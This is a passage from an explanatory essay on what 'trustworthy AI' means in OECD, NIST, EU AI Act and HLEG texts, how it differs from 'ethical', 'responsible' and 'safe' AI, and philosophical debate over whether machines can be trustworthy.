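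Under the OECD's text, AI actors "should respect the rule of law" throughout a system's life. An employer that ignores a legal duty to commission an audit has arguably failed to do so, though the rule of law usually means that the law binds everyone, including the government, which is a broader idea than compliance with each local rule. Even if the employer has failed, the text does not settle whether the tool is still trustworthy.

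Under NIST's framework, the tool could have all seven characteristics even without the audit. The missing audit falls under two tasks in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out how an organisation should manage risk. Govern 1.1 is to ensure that legal requirements involving AI are "understood, managed, and documented", and Map 1.1 is to understand the laws that apply where the organisation will use the system. An employer that carried out both tasks would discover that the audit was missing before using the tool.

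These safeguards have two gaps. The first is that NIST lets organisations choose which tasks to carry out, so an employer might skip the relevant ones. The second is that NIST's task on independent review accepts either outside assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. The employer's tests meet that standard but not the city's. So NIST's framework covers legal compliance, but it treats a breach as a management failure that doesn't by itself make the tool untrustworthy.

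### "Trustworthy" in the EU AI Act

Under Article 1, one purpose of the EU AI Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", but the Act sets no legal test for trustworthiness. Article 3 defines 68 terms but does not define "trustworthy". *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, a critique of the Act's idea of trust, treats the phrase in Article 1 as a political statement as well as a legal one.

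Recital 27 comes closest to a definition. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but create no duties. This one refers to the HLEG's Guidelines and lists their seven requirements, now called "non-binding ethical principles". Several of them become binding duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. Providers of such systems must manage risks, govern their data, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Environmental sustainability is left mainly to voluntary codes of conduct. A regulator can therefore penalise a company for breaking a specific duty, but not for selling AI that is "untrustworthy".

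Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal and traced the idea back to its 2020 White Paper, which promised an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI. The proposal aimed to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness" by requiring conformity assessments, checks that a high-risk system meets the rules before it goes on sale. Those rules follow from a ranking of risks, and systems whose risks are "unacceptable" are banned. In effect, a system counts as trustworthy once its risks are low enough for the authorities to accept.

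Accepting a risk is different from trusting the organisation behind it. A traveller may accept the risk of flying with an airline she distrusts because it is the only one serving her route. An applicant may have good reason to distrust an employer's software, even if it is low-risk, because she knows how the employer treats people. Laux and colleagues conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that the EU promises more than regulation can deliver. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports a similar criticism from healthcare, where trust depends on relationships between patients, providers and regulators, and reducing a product's risks does little for those relationships.

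The final Act kept the feature that worries these critics. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks until the remainder "is judged to be acceptable", and the providers initially make that judgement themselves. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser, 2023) describes the dispute over how much risk management is enough, which was still going on while lawmakers negotiated the text.

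The best answer to the objection is that the Act uses acceptable risk as evidence of trustworthiness, not as its meaning. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, a 2024 article on the adopted text, develops this view. Hardly anyone who deals with an AI system can inspect it, so people need signs they can understand. The Act provides "proxies of trustworthiness", the article's term for risk controls, certification, and the CE marking that shows a product meets EU rules. Regulators oversee the process. Drivers similarly rely on crash tests without believing that a good result is enough to make a car maker trustworthy.

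This answers the charge of confusion, since lawmakers can use a proxy without confusing it with what it stands for. It also fits the Act's text, which keeps the wider ethical principles in the recital and imposes duties that concern risk. But a proxy is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and for most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A job applicant who sees a CE marking on hiring software is therefore relying largely on the provider's own assessment, backed by the threat of penalties. This makes the objection stronger as a warning about how much people can learn from the marking than as a point about definitions.

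Much of the detail depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows them complies with the duties they cover. Those bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties until the standards and other support were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

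### Governments and researchers use the words differently

If policymakers want systems with these qualities, researchers have to work on them. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) tested how well policymakers' and researchers' vocabularies match. They read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and marked the terms each one used. For the research side, they used a classifier to select 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021 out of a database of about 184 million. About one in seven of these (322,209) had a title or abstract containing at least one term from a list based on NIST's characteristics. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each of 13 terms, 650 in all.

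Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. In the research papers the most common were reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias, so only security was on both lists. The gap between policy and research was widest for accountability, which 276 papers mentioned in 2021, compared with 14,812 that mentioned reliability. Only 12 percent of the papers mentioned more than one term, which suggests that few researchers treat trustworthiness as the combination of qualities that governments describe.

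The hand-read sample shows that the counts exaggerate the gap. About a third of the "reliability" papers were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" abstracts used the word in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination, such as the numerical "weights and biases" inside a model. Some of the "security" papers were about food security. Accountability may also be rare because it concerns who answers for a system, a question more for lawyers and managers than for computer scientists. All the papers predate NIST's 2023 framework, so they could not have followed its definitions.

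Governments also disagree about what "fairness" means. Toney-Wails and colleagues found that four of the five countries connect it with preventing discrimination. Canada instead relies on its legal tradition of procedural fairness, which entitles an applicant to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing and reasons for the decision. A system could satisfy one of these ideas and fail the other. Companies add to the confusion. Amazon's definitions of explainability and interpretability, for example, are nearly the reverse of NIST's.

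The three researchers still concluded that the differences are small enough to bridge. That is plausible for the five countries they studied, which had all signed up to the OECD's principles and were chosen partly because they are close American allies. The conclusion applies less clearly to China, or to the EU, whose documents they did not include. An earlier CSET brief on the same problem, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, is named after a film character who points out that a companion keeps misusing a word.

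### The revision of the NIST framework

The American definition may soon change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The OECD, whose members include the United States, had added misinformation and environmental sustainability to its own principles in May 2024.

None of the seven characteristics has a banned subject as its heading, so the list could stay as it is. The tasks are more likely to change, because Govern 3 covers "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in the teams that manage risk and Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. NIST could also change its discussion of fairness, which it explains partly in terms of "equality and equity". If NIST deleted the environmental task, its framework would lose its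 clearest overlap with the HLEG's requirement on environmental well-being.

NIST had not published version 1.1 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) by late March 2026, according to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide from RiskTemplate, which sells compliance documents. The revision is in progress, according to a notice above the framework's online text. NIST has kept using both the framework and the term "trustworthy AI". In April 2026 it released a concept note for guidance on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", according to the news site AlgeriaTech. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for testing AI systems that builds on the AI RMF's call for testing and was open for comment until 6 October.

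## How does "trustworthy" AI differ from "ethical", "responsible" and "safe" AI?

Governments also call the AI they want "ethical", "responsible" or "safe", often in the same document as "trustworthy". The words overlap, but they are about different things. "Ethical" is a judgement about values, and "safe" is a judgement about harm. "Responsible" usually describes the people and organisations behind a system. "Trustworthy" concerns whether people have good reason to rely on a system.

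### Who promoted each label

According to Stix, "ethical AI" had one of the earliest and strongest influences on public debate, helped by a wave of ethics charters. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The label doesn't specify whose values count. Stix notes that it can also mislead people into thinking the machine itself is a moral agent.

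Stix suggests that companies liked "responsible AI" because it seemed more precise than words that invoke ethics. Governments also use the term. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in which "responsible" describes how armed forces use the technology. A buyer learns little about a product from this label, because a company can follow a careful process and still release a faulty product.

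Researchers worried about advanced systems and the British government, which hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023, made "safe AI" a prominent political term. The HLEG did the same for "trustworthy AI" with its Ethics Guidelines.

Two other labels are about doing good. "Beneficial AI" came from the research community, above all from the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. 5,720 people signed the conference's principles. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, uses "AI for good" as its slogan for projects that apply AI to the UN's development goals.

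An AI system can fit some of the four main labels but not others. The New York hiring tool, for example, works well but never had the independent audit that the city requires.

| Label | What it is about | An official text that uses it | The unaudited hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Whether AI conforms to moral values | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Probably passes, if it treats applicants fairly |
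| Responsible | How people build and use AI | US-led military declaration (2023) | Fails, because the employer skipped a required check |
| Safe | Whether AI causes unacceptable harm | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Passes, because it endangers nobody's life, health or property |
| Trustworthy | Whether AI deserves people's reliance | Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Fails under the HLEG's definition, because it is not lawful |

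### Official texts mix the labels

Trust was not among the most common values in AI guidelines when governments were choosing their terms. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of principles from governments, companies and other organisations, and counted how many included each value. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each. Trust ranked eighth of eleven values, appearing in 28, and one document warned against trusting AI too much.

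The survey ended in spring 2019, around the time the HLEG published its final text, so it shows the field just before "trustworthy AI" spread. It counted trust as one principle among others, whereas the HLEG used trustworthiness as the name for the whole list, so the count may understate the word's appeal as a heading. Even so, governments didn't simply adopt the most common term. "Responsible" wasn't a better-defined alternative either, since Jobin and her colleagues found that guidelines often referred to "responsible AI" but rarely defined responsibility.

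Official texts soon combined these words, but inconsistently. The HLEG made "ethical" one of the three components of "trustworthy". UNESCO's Recommendation on ethics nearly reversed this by treating trustworthiness as something AI needs in order to embody ethical values. The OECD's phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" applies "responsible" to people and "trustworthy" to systems. According to NIST, responsible design and deployment help to make a system safe, and safety is one characteristic of a trustworthy system.

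Recent publications still mix "trustworthy" and "responsible". *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a joint report by Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, uses both terms in the title of its guideline *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), and the guideline's chapters on safety and security, fairness and explainability would fit under either.

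The difference between these terms matters most when a reader mistakes a promise about a company's conduct for a promise about its product. A company that commits itself to "responsible AI" may mean only that it has an ethics board and a review procedure, but a hospital that buys its software may think the software itself is trustworthy.

Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "trustworthy" either. Mitja Kara, citing the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt, calls trustworthiness a "conceptual sponge". *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University, traces the lack of a definition to four different views of trust. Some people treat trust as something to measure, some as part of a social contract, and some as a question of who has power over whom, while a more pragmatic group cares mainly about everyday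 checking. A discussion at one university can't show how common each view is, but it helps to explain why drafting another definition might not produce agreement. For example, a measured error rate will not satisfy someone whose complaint is that nobody asked her before installing the system.

### Two meanings of "safe AI"

People use "safe" in two ways. In official lists, it means roughly what it means for lifts or medicines. NIST borrows its definition from an international standard, by which a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The European Commission's summary of the HLEG's Guidelines likewise groups safety with technical robustness.

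Researchers who study advanced AI often use "safety" to mean preventing much larger harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control over AI systems that nobody has a clear way to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of some 30 governments, covers both. It also covers bias, privacy and effects on jobs, so even specialists do not always keep to the narrower use.

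The everyday meaning works well for a product with a known purpose. A manufacturer can define the conditions in which a surgical robot will operate and test it under those conditions. This is much harder for a general-purpose model, because users will find uses that no tester listed. NIST mentions misuse and the ability to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. The OECD went a little further in 2024, when it added a provision on overriding systems. But these are brief items in long lists, and the HLEG left long-term risks to a footnote after its members failed to agree on them.

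Safety work that focuses on catastrophe can miss other serious harms. If a welfare agency's software wrongly cut off thousands of disabled claimants, it could ruin their lives. But it would pose no threat of escaping human control, and an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would have no reason to examine it. So "safe" in this sense is not simply a stricter version of "trustworthy". A system could pass every test for catastrophic risk and still be unlawful, or meet the usual requirements for trustworthy AI in one setting and have capabilities that would be dangerous in another.

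For a time, diplomats put safety first. Britain called the 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and its declaration emphasized catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Later hosts dropped "safety" from the title. The 2024 meeting was the AI Seoul Summit, with innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. France held an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

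Some governments also renamed the bodies they had set up to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would focus on serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In Britain, at least, officials dropped the word "safety", partly because it had come to cover so much else, but kept much of the work on severe harms.

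### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the label "trustworthy" makes no sense when applied to a machine, a problem the other labels mostly avoid. Metzinger, the HLEG member who criticised the Guidelines, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" in an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also warned that good, robust AI would only help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively.

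Joanna Bryson (2018), a computer scientist, made a similar argument in *AI & Global Governance* five weeks before the HLEG released its draft. She described trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. AI cannot be anyone's peer, she argued, because it is a set of techniques for developing software. More importantly, nobody should need to trust it, because developers can keep records of how they built and tested a system, and courts can hold them liable for the damage it causes. She cited driverless car crashes, after which investigators could establish within a week what the car had detected and why it acted as it did.

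Good records reduce the need for trust, as Bryson argues, but they don't remove it, because most people depend on someone else to check them. Bryson could reply that this is trust in auditors and courts, which is where she wants people to place it.

The philosopher Mark Ryan gives the most detailed version of the objection in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Ryan argues that when we trust someone, we have confidence in them, believe they are competent and make ourselves vulnerable to what they do. AI can meet these three conditions. But we can also feel betrayed by people we trust, because we expected them to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. If a computer won't start, its owner may be disappointed but has no grounds to feel betrayed. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His female staff can rely on him while the sanctions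 last, but he is not trustworthy.

Under some theories, any rational prediction of good behaviour counts as trust, so people can trust AI. Ryan argues that this is only reliance, and proposes that policymakers say "reliable AI" instead. He warns that if they keep saying "trustworthy AI", people will treat machines as if they were human, and companies will find it easier to blame the machine when something goes wrong.

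The HLEG had anticipated part of this. It acknowledged that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and explained that the term also covered "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context". Smuha likewise applies the three components to the actors and processes involved in AI. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for the system and the people and processes around it, much as "a trustworthy airline" covers the company, its pilots and mechanics, and the condition of its planes.

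This reply mostly works. Ryan accepts that people can trust the organisations behind AI, and objects only to including the technology. The HLEG did include it, but readers can take "trustworthy" to mean reliable when it describes the machine, and apply its moral sense only to people. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the shorthand does harm, and there is little evidence that it does. Stix shares Ryan's worry that the phrase could shift responsibility onto the machine, but calls it speculative and says it does not reflect any discussion in policy. In principle, people can also call AI trustworthy and still hold its makers responsible. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt take seriously the possibility that future AI will be something like a mind, yet still insist that the makers of "trustworthy AI" are responsible for what it does.

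Ryan's replacement term, "reliable AI", would also lose the ethical part of the meaning. A government could track its critics with facial recognition that never fails, which is the kind of case Metzinger feared. The system would be reliable, but it would not be trustworthy under the HLEG's definition because it would violate fundamental rights. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* defends the phrase on similar grounds. It argues that people need a term for the ethical side of how AI is designed and used, and that they can have one if they treat trust in AI and trust between people as distinct kinds of trust with a common core.

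Despite its title, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Ori Freiman, 2022) does not defend the phrase, and it largely accepts that treating machines as moral agents leads people to put responsibility in the wrong place. But Freiman predicted that policymakers would keep using the term whatever philosophers thought, and argued that the effort of correcting them would be better directed at the people and institutions with power over AI. Governments and industry do still use the phrase in 2026, as Freiman predicted. Freiman's advice is useful to campaigners, but it does not answer Metzinger, because the phrase's popularity doesn't show that it makes sense.

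The replies also leave a different confusion in place. Stix lists five meanings that the phrase runs together:

1. People trust the technology to work properly and safely.
2. The technology deserves the trust of those who use or encounter it.
3. Those people see it as trustworthy.
4. Those people experience it as trustworthy.
5. The technology deserves everyone's trust.

Ryan accepts that people can expect a machine to work properly, as long as nobody calls that trust. He objects to the claim that a machine *deserves* trust, and the HLEG can answer him by also considering the people behind the machine. But that answer doesn't establish whose trust the system deserves. A hiring tool might serve an employer well and still give applicants good reason for suspicion, so it could deserve its users' trust without deserving everyone's. Whether a system deserves trust is also different from how people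 see and experience it, which a company can change with a friendly voice or a well-chosen logo without changing the software.

The EU met the same difficulty when it applied the word to people. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act would have restricted public authorities' use of systems that score people's "trustworthiness". ALLAI, an organisation founded by three HLEG members, objected that the word was too vague and asked what a person's trustworthiness was. Lawmakers left the word out of that ban in the final Act. Stix asks why anyone would use it to evaluate technology if nobody can measure it in a person. The HLEG could fairly answer that it had at least listed requirements for technology, but readers would not know those requirements from the word alone.

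### What a policy of "building trust" would change

Suppose a health service offers an app that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. The app misses many cancers on dark skin, but patients trust it, and some who get a reassuring result never see a doctor. Now suppose the app is accurate for everyone and the service has good evidence of this, but patients refuse to use it and wait months for an appointment. Patients can die as a result of either error. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, calls the first "misplaced trust" and the second "misplaced mistrust".

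If building trust means persuading people, it helps only with the accurate app. Persuading patients to trust the faulty app would do harm, because more of them would rely on it. Downloads and poll ratings would rise in both cases, so officials who judged their success by those figures would not notice the difference. The faulty app needs better data and testing, and trust in it ought to fall until it has them.

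The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls trust a prerequisite for its approach and says that, to achieve it, the trustworthiness of AI should be ensured, so the EU did not propose to rely on persuasion alone. Under this policy, developers would first repair a faulty medical app, and patients would then have a reason to use it. But O'Neill points out that trustworthiness is neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining trust. Patients may still avoid the repaired app, in which case an honest information campaign is worthwhile. They may also have trusted the faulty app all along, which leaves a government that wants more uptake with little incentive to look for the fault.

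Freiman draws on the ethicists Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who argue that distrust can expose social problems. If patients with dark skin were the first to stop using a health app, their distrust would be a reason to test how well it worked for them. A health service that aimed to raise trust might send them a reassuring leaflet instead of testing the app.
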